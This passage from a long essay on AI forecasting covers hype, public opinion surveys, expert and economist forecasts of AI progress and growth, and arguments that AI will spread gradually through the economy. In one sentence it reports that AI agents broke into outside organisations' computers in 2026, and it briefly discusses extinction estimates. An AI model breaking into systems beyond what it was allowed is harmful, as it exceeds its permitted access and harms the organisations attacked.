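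Critics can spread exaggerated claims too. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and then warns about the consequences. For example, a critic who says that an advertising system can control voters' minds is repeating the company's own sales pitch. A critic of AI can do the same by assuming that a product will replace every lawyer and arguing only about who should be blamed. Vinsel's idea gives readers a reason to check a company's claims before debating their consequences. Some of those claims may still be true, so it doesn't justify dismissing every warning that makes AI sound powerful.

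Campaigners' incentives are less clear. Drama attracts attention, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work in campaigning, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Events in 2026 fit their argument. Communities resisted new data centres, and developers cancelled a record number in the first quarter, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Campaigners may therefore draw more people to a planning meeting by talking about noise and electricity bills than about extinction.

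Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and that this made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, in his view, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions. This is one executive's impression, and he has a commercial interest in how people see both the risks and the opportunities. If he is right, though, political debate moved from alarm about AI to enthusiasm for it, with little discussion of gradual change.

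### What the public believes

People who hear many dramatic claims about AI don't necessarily come to believe them. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, on his blog How to Think About Technology (2026), Vinsel argues that hype encourages people to try a new tool, but they keep using it only if they find it useful. He thinks people trust their own experience more than hype, and he describes the adoption of generative AI so far as normal and even boring. This is a plausible account of whether someone keeps using a chatbot, but nobody has experienced superintelligence, so people can't correct what they have read about it in the same way.

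Surveys show more unease than apocalyptic fear. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a more positive result from an international survey, in which the share of people who said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025.

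The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different populations and someone may find a translation app helpful while worrying about a world in which AI is everywhere. Neither question covers how much will change or how fast, so the surveys don't measure how many people expect a mundane outcome.

In the last of three studies in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), 4,800 Americans rated several possible effects of AI from 1 to 10. They thought existential risks were less likely within the next ten years than either AI's benefits or immediate harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Participants came from an online panel balanced by gender and ideology rather than a random sample of the country, but the result gives little support to the idea that the public expects doom.

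Respondents gave existential risks about the same score for impact as immediate harms, even though the question asked how significant each outcome would be if it occurred. Perhaps people regard them as similar. The scale may also have hidden a difference, since anyone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can score the end of humanity only one point higher.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

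Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the "distraction hypothesis", the claim that warnings about extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does. They recruited 10,800 people for three experiments between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

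As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large and reliable distraction effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

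The experiments also test only one form of distraction. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, whereas people who follow AI closely may read such warnings for years. Many critics worry less about private opinions than about limited legislative time, newspaper space and research money. After reading about extinction, a minister might remain just as concerned about biased welfare software but spend less time on it. No group read about gradual change, so the experiments can't show whether dramatic headlines make a mundane outcome seem less likely.

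### Attention and stakes

It may be reasonable to give extreme outcomes more attention than their probability alone would justify. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to this and similar complaints. Its title refers to the idea that the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so a government that ignored it because it was unlikely would be making a bad mistake.

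This argument is a strong reply to the view that attention should match probability, but it has limits. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence for a particular catastrophe meets even a low standard, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would qualify. The argument also justifies only attention that could help. A serious inquiry into how to contain AI agents might reduce the danger, while 80 million views of a frightening post may achieve nothing. The stakes of gradual change are not small either, since it could affect the work and income of billions of people for decades, and it may be much more likely than catastrophe.

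In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, which also gave people reasons for alarm that had little to do with storytelling. According to Fortune, people still mostly found AI astonishing when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology. Some of the greater alarm three years later may be a sensible response to new evidence. A researcher who only counted alarming articles could not distinguish such a response from sensationalism.

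The same difficulty arises when a prominent person becomes more worried. In *Delegation and Destruction*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama writes that he has come to appreciate AI's dangers better as he has learned more about "what the future of AI might look like". His change of mind is reasonable if he learned facts about what AI systems do, but he may mainly have come across detailed accounts of possible futures. Such accounts make a danger easier to imagine, which is enough to raise people's estimates of it. A reader deciding whether to agree with him would need to know what facts are behind his new view and whether they would be surprising if AI were developing gradually.

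## How much probability forecasters give to each kind of future

People who hear a lot about AI and extinction may still think extinction unlikely, so researchers have to ask them how much probability they give to gradual change. Researchers have surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. Some asked how capable AI will become, some how fast the economy will grow, and some only whether the result will be good or bad. None of the main surveys included a direct question about the probability of a mundane outcome, so readers have to infer it from the answers to other questions.

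### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much probability forecasters give to each kind of future. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they asked the same people about both AI progress and the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers offered experts $100 an hour, but only about 3 per cent of those they contacted finished it.

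Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues warned respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay the use of AI even after it has these abilities.

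The table gives each group's average probability for the three scenarios. It also gives median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming rapid progress.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth, no scenario assumed | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
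| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Forecasts vary more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 60 per cent or more, while another quarter gave it less than 17 per cent.

A mundane outcome doesn't match any single level of progress, as with the OECD's scenarios, so the 39 per cent for slow progress is not the probability of a mundane outcome. The economists also forecast how each scenario would affect the economy. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025.

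| Scenario | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| None assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

The growth figures are annual averages for the five years before each date. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects growth below the average of about 4 per cent that the United States had between 1951 and 1973. Labour force participation would fall to a level last seen before women entered the workforce in large numbers, with roughly 10 million fewer people in the labour force because of AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of the country's wealth, the largest share since the late 1930s. Many people would suffer from these big changes, but each has a precedent. No group's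 median was close to the 30 per cent annual growth that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

### What medians hide

A reader can check whether the economists' answers fit together by weighting their growth forecasts for 2050 by the probabilities of the scenarios:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6 per cent.

Their direct forecast, with no scenario assumed, was 2.5 per cent, which is close to the calculated figure. For the AI experts, the same calculation gives 3.7 per cent, well above their direct forecast of 3.0 per cent.

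This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because weighting by probability works for means and these forecasts are medians. Suppose five economists predict growth of 2, 3, 3.5, 5 and 20 per cent under rapid progress. Their median is 3.5 and their mean is 6.7. Using the mean would raise the economists' overall figure from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent because of one forecast. High forecasts would similarly raise the mean for the real AI experts, a quarter of whom predicted growth of 10 per cent or more in 2050 if progress is rapid.

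A median growth forecast can also hide a fear of catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and otherwise expects growth of around 2.5 per cent, will still give a median close to 2.5 per cent. Near-normal growth forecasts therefore indicate what people think is most likely, but are weak evidence of how worried they are.

The economists were much less certain about a world of rapid progress. The typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050, with a 10 per cent chance that growth would be lower and a 10 per cent chance that it would be higher. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' views of that world and found a 14 per cent chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050. Since the economists gave rapid progress itself a 14 per cent chance, this route to a collapse in employment has a probability of about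 2 per cent, a small risk that a government looking only at the median would not plan for.

### Why they expect ordinary growth from extraordinary machines

The economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their growth forecast of 2.5 per cent is barely above the recent average of 2.4. In their written explanations, they most often said that new technology takes a long time to spread and raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres to slow the adoption of AI. Some thought that rapid progress might itself reduce growth by causing unrest, war or large numbers of people to leave work.

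The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent annual growth is also optimistic compared with the two other forecasts for the late 2040s that Karger and colleagues found, which were 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. A gap of about one percentage point a year becomes large over time, since an economy growing by 2.5 per cent a year doubles in 28 years, compared with 20 years at 3.5 per cent.

The forecasts may also have stayed too close to the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, a possibility Karger and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which led the study, the fifth of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh every obstacle. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure.

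The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 per cent came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Another 16 per cent came from disagreement about how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how likely each level was. This suggests that economists who expect a gradual future mostly don't base that view on an expectation of slow AI progress.

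The result depends on economists having similar systems in mind when they read the same description. The rapid-progress scenario has no upper limit, so it includes both an AI that narrowly beats most professionals and the superintelligence of *AI 2027*. If one economist imagined the first and another the second, their disagreement about AI would look like a disagreement about economics in the figures. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics. That is reassuring about their sample, but probably few of the economists in it had superintelligence in mind.

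### Good and bad outcomes

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them to divide 100 per cent probability among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A scale from good to bad doesn't show how much change they expect or how fast they expect it.

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

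The format may have encouraged this, since people who are unsure tend to give every listed option some probability. But the 2022 survey also included direct questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports medians of about 5 to 10 per cent, close to the median for the extremely bad outcome. So the list alone doesn't explain the researchers' fears, though naming a single disaster can also inflate its probability.

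AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers gave a median probability of 10 per cent to extinction or similar disempowerment, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18 per cent because a minority gave very high figures; 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at a quarter or more. About one in ten of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. Their concern can't be a reaction to the AI incidents of 2026, which happened after they answered.

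Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it is drawn from. Some people from these companies are much more worried. In videos published by Palisade Research, which campaigns on AI risk, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade recruited its interviewees through its own contacts and included a disproportionate number from safety teams. Their answers therefore cannot show how common such views are inside the companies.

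A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe leaves 90 per cent for everything else, and we can't tell from the answers how much of that 90 per cent is gradual change. The 2022 survey gives some reason to think that many AI researchers expect an upheaval eventually. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of first matching them at every task, and an 80 per cent chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically. Growth forecasts that stop at 2050 would miss much of this upheaval.

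The same researchers also gave answers that seem to point to a much slower future. In the latest survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than the date in the 2023 survey. But they gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, interpret the later date for occupations in the 2023 survey as allowing for the time the economy needs to deploy AI.

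That interpretation is doubtful, though it would make the 56-year gap strong evidence for gradual change. The question was about when machines could do every occupation, not when employers would replace the workers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The researchers' answers therefore look inconsistent, and Sarma and colleagues note that small changes in wording can also move the dates by ten to fifteen years. Anyone who uses one of the two dates to argue for a fast or slow future should explain why it is more trustworthy than the other.

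### Catastrophes that fit inside normal growth

Some surveys seem to contradict the calm economic forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent.

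The risks overlap, though, and experts who judge many dangers separately are likely to overestimate their total. The definition of catastrophe matters even more. It included events that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of American annual output. A series of cyberattacks could pass the cost threshold in a year when the economy grew by 2.5 per cent, so these experts may well expect both serious harm and ordinary growth.

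The public's answers also depend on what people are asked. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least some risk that AI could do so. A few months earlier, the public in the Karger study had forecast annual growth of 2.4 per cent to 2030. People can hold both views because they can see a risk without thinking it likely. In an October survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 9.7 per cent expected it to be extremely bad. The 9.7 per cent is a share of respondents, not a probability, so its closeness to AI Impacts' median of 10 per cent doesn't mean the two results agree.

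### The Persuasion Tournament and the expert panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument can bring such estimates closer together. 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were 0.4 and 2 per cent.

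Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Neither group has a track record of forecasting extinction, and the results of the tournament's short-term questions have not shown either group to be a good judge of AI. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

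The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys AI specialists, economists, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. The institute asked what share of the panel would choose each progress scenario at the end of 2030, but in its first results it mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent for rapid progress while giving it no chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

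LEAP repeated part of the Karger survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the original. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5 per cent in both surveys, while for 2050 it was 3.0 per cent in LEAP's and 2.5 per cent in the original. The surveys sampled different people, so it isn't clear how much opinion had changed, but LEAP's economists did not expect a very different economy even though they thought rapid progress was twice as likely.

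The panel's 51 computer scientists were more concerned about the effects of rapid progress. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 50 per cent, and a quarter of them expected 30 per cent or less. But when no scenario was assumed, even they expected growth of 3.0 per cent.

### Does the ordinary future get too little probability?

When not told what to assume about AI, every group in these two surveys forecast growth of between 2.4 and 3.0 per cent a year for both 2030 and 2050. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and ordinary Americans already seem to treat normal growth as the most likely future, so anyone who claims that people underestimate the probability of gradual change would have to show that it is higher than these groups already think.

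The claim that people give the gradual path too little probability is easier to defend for smaller groups. A quarter of the AI experts in the Karger study, when asked for a forecast without assuming any particular scenario, expected economic growth of 5.5 per cent or more in 2050, more than double the recent rate. If the economists are right, those experts give the gradual path too little probability, and so do people who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent. These people may strongly influence how companies and governments think about AI. But the complaint is then about a particular community, and what most forecasters believe can't settle it.

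An economy could grow at an ordinary 2.5 per cent a year while a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove. Forecasts of ordinary growth can therefore include some dystopian futures as well as mundane ones, and they don't directly measure whether institutions are coping.

There is better evidence that forecasters have underestimated how fast the technology is improving. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The scenarios in the Karger survey may also be falling behind actual progress. By February 2026, AI systems had reached a 12-hour time horizon, already close to what the slow scenario describes for software in 2030, though that scenario also covers robots and research. Still, a forecaster who gave a 39 per cent chance that AI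 would get no further than the slow scenario by 2030 should probably lower it.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated social change by as much. If the economists raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent, and gave slow progress 20 and moderate progress 30, their weighted growth forecast for 2050 would rise only from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent. If they were certain of rapid progress, it would be 3.5 per cent. The changes are small because the economists expect little extra growth even from very capable systems. A forecaster can also be right about the technology and wrong about its effects, as Kokotajlo was in his 2021 essay.

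This defence works only if the economists are right about what capable AI would do, and nobody has a track record on that question. The people who underestimated AI may have made the same kind of mistake about its consequences, for instance by assuming that progress will always resemble past progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to tell whose probabilities deserve trust. Forecasts conditional on rapid progress can't be scored unless rapid progress happens.

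Forecasts of how much people use AI can be checked sooner. The economists estimated that generative AI would assist with 10 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 3 per cent in 2024, or with 24 per cent if AI progressed rapidly. If the share passed 24 per cent by 2028, they would have underestimated how quickly AI spreads at work as well as how quickly it improves, and their forecasts of moderate growth would be harder to trust. If the share stayed near 10 per cent while AI systems kept exceeding expectations, the forecasters' mistake about the technology would have mattered much less.

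## How AI could spread gradually through the economy

The most common reason economists gave for expecting nearly normal growth, even from very capable AI, was that new technology takes a long time to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed that idea into a full argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

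Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if the systems keep improving quickly. They therefore found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. They think neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. Evidence against it would have to come mainly from how fast people and organisations change what they do.

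### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change until using them is routine. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a legal research tool. The table extends that example and adds the measures and obstacles that Narayanan lists for each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank.

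| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Researchers crowd into the same approach |
| Innovation | A legal research tool that uses the model | Trials of how much the tool helps | Unreliable results and the last details of a working product |
| Adoption | Individual lawyers start using the tool | Surveys | Time to learn, worries about safety |
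| Diffusion | Firms change their staffing and fees, courts change their rules | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is evidence only of progress in invention. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests how well people recall and apply information, which language models do well, and lawyers' daily work is different. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is general, because the tasks that are easiest to test tend to be the least like professional work.

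Developers also need the later stages to improve the earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because developers had to test them on real roads, collect the failures and try again. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two such delays in their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has faults.

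How much this slows AI depends on how many jobs resemble driving and how many resemble chess. Programming is closer to chess than most office work is, because a computer can run a program and check whether it passes a test. It is also one of the fields where AI has advanced fastest. Developers cannot run many quick trials of a merger or a custody case, but the skills AI learns from coding might carry over to such work.

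### What holds up each stage

An AI system can be capable of a task without being reliable enough to do it alone. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to assess an insurance claim, and an AI system gets 95 per cent of claims right, but nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. If the clerk can check each answer in 5 minutes and redo the bad ones, the average claim takes 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 6 minutes. If the AI is just as accurate but checking takes 16 minutes because the clerk has to reread most of the file, the average is 17 minutes, and the firm saves only 15 per cent of the clerk's time.

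Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They think firms will want this for business reasons, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That reasoning is convincing as long as mistakes are common and expensive. As mistakes become rarer, a firm will be more tempted to stop checking, and a competitor that has already stopped will have lower costs.

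Safety concerns slow adoption most in fields where errors can kill. The hospital software company Epic tested a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use such cases to argue that AI products take decades to spread through safety-critical fields. To avoid this kind of failure, hospitals have to test a tool on their own patients, and another hospital's results may not save them much time.

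Training data also lacks some of the knowledge an AI system needs. Companies keep part of it secret, and much of the rest is tacit knowledge that people have gained from experience and never written down. A new employee learns over months, for example, which supplier always delivers late or which manager has to hear about a problem first. An AI agent could perhaps learn this too if a firm let it read every email and sit in on every meeting, but privacy and security rules often prevent that.

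AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Surveys in which most doctors report using AI seem to support the paper, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one of them, by the American Medical Association, counted the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage reckless use. But the figures are two years old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

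Radiology shows that a job can outlast a prediction that machines will take it over. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have identified anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain this growth. He concludes that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Another possible explanation is that hospitals order more scans when each one costs less to read, though this would protect radiologists only while a person still has to sign the report.

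Institutions can take even longer to adapt. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious. No one person can decide to modernise it, because the government, the airlines and the controllers all have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of coordination much less predictable than the time individual users take to learn a tool.

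People often overlook these delays because they can get a new model on the day a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason for longer before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also think instant access explains why AI seems to be spreading much faster than the internet did. In the 1990s people got used to the internet gradually while they waited for prices to fall, but now they have to decide whether to use each new AI tool as soon as they hear of it.

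Part of this evidence now looks weaker. OpenAI greatly increased the use of thinking models by letting GPT-5 choose one automatically, so a product change removed that obstacle almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed ChatGPT's rapid early growth because, in the year after reaching its first 100 million users, it had added only another 100 million. Its user base later grew several times larger. Obstacles that a software company can remove by itself are therefore a poor reason to expect decades of delay, and liability, regulation and reorganisation are better reasons.

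The argument also has limits that its authors acknowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that someone who wants to use AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

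A larger difficulty is that the four stages explain why there is a delay but not how long it lasts. AI would transform the economy in six years if each of the three stages after invention took two years, and in thirty if each took ten. Someone who expects rapid change could accept the whole causal chain and disagree only about the durations. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological" for those who share their understanding of cause and effect, but their prediction that change will take decades is not tautological. They base it on history, especially the electrification of factories.

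### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described the spread of electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to supply half.

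In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. *AI's three stage revolution*, which draws on Warren Devine's history of the period, describes how factories switched to electric power in three steps. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Later they used several motors, each driving a group of machines. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory instead of along a shaft.

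Most of the benefit came from that rearrangement. Owners reasonably delayed it because their steam engines still worked and the best layouts often required a new building. David estimated that electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept the shafts.

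The comparison with electrification supports the claim that firms need to reorganise, but it is weaker evidence that this will take forty years. Factory owners had to wait for power lines and pay for new buildings, whereas most offices already have the computers and connections they need to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has removed one source of delay, but they think it has sped up diffusion only slightly. Narayanan also cites the internet. Most knowledge work now depends on it, but he argues that it took a few decades to change how people work and had only small effects on productivity.

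Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity can be lowest while firms are reorganising. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units a day with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, even though those ten people are building something valuable. If the redesign later lets all 100 employees produce 120 units a day in total, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. On a graph, the dip and rise look like the letter J.

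Accountants and statisticians mostly don't count redesigned processes and retrained staff as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent higher if official statistics had counted such investment connected with computer hardware and software.

People can misuse the J-curve to explain away any disappointing result, since a firm that wastes money on AI also has low productivity. To distinguish waste from a J-curve, researchers need to check whether the hidden investment is taking place. One American survey gives little sign of it in small businesses. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that half of small-business workers use AI at work, but only about one in ten respondents had been offered formal training.

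### How bottlenecks limit the gains

If AI does 30 per cent of the work in a job instantly, the other 70 per cent still takes as long as before, so output per hour can rise to at most about 1.43 times its old level (1/0.7). If AI only doubles the speed of that 30 per cent, what used to take an hour takes 0.85 of an hour (0.7 + 0.3/2), and output per hour rises to about 1.18 times its old level.

| Share of the job that AI does instantly | Maximum output per hour, compared with before |
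|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human time |

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that the hardest problems in a field determine how far AI can transform it. In a talk posted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen says he thinks human bottlenecks will keep AI's contribution to about half a percentage point of extra growth. The table shows why this reasoning is strong for today's partial automation but much weaker if AI can eventually do nearly everything. Going from 30 to 50 per cent automation raises the maximum from 1.43 to 2, while going from 90 to 99 per cent raises it from 10 to 100.

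The share of working time that AI could take over can also be a poor guide to how much faster customers get what they want. A planning application may take 100 days, with officials reading and writing for five days and waiting for consultations, site visits and a committee for the rest. If AI did all the reading and writing, the applicant would still wait 95 days. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of the work that earlier technology had already made efficient, while the bottleneck remains because of regulation or some other outside constraint.

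The gains from faster work can even cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, each side has to read twice as many, and the client may get no better result for the money. Workers also don't turn all the time they save into output. In the survey of small businesses, 59 per cent of workers said they used saved time to do more or better work, but 28 per cent said they avoided extra hours and 23 per cent said they took breaks or did personal tasks. Workers benefit from shorter hours, but GDP doesn't include that benefit.

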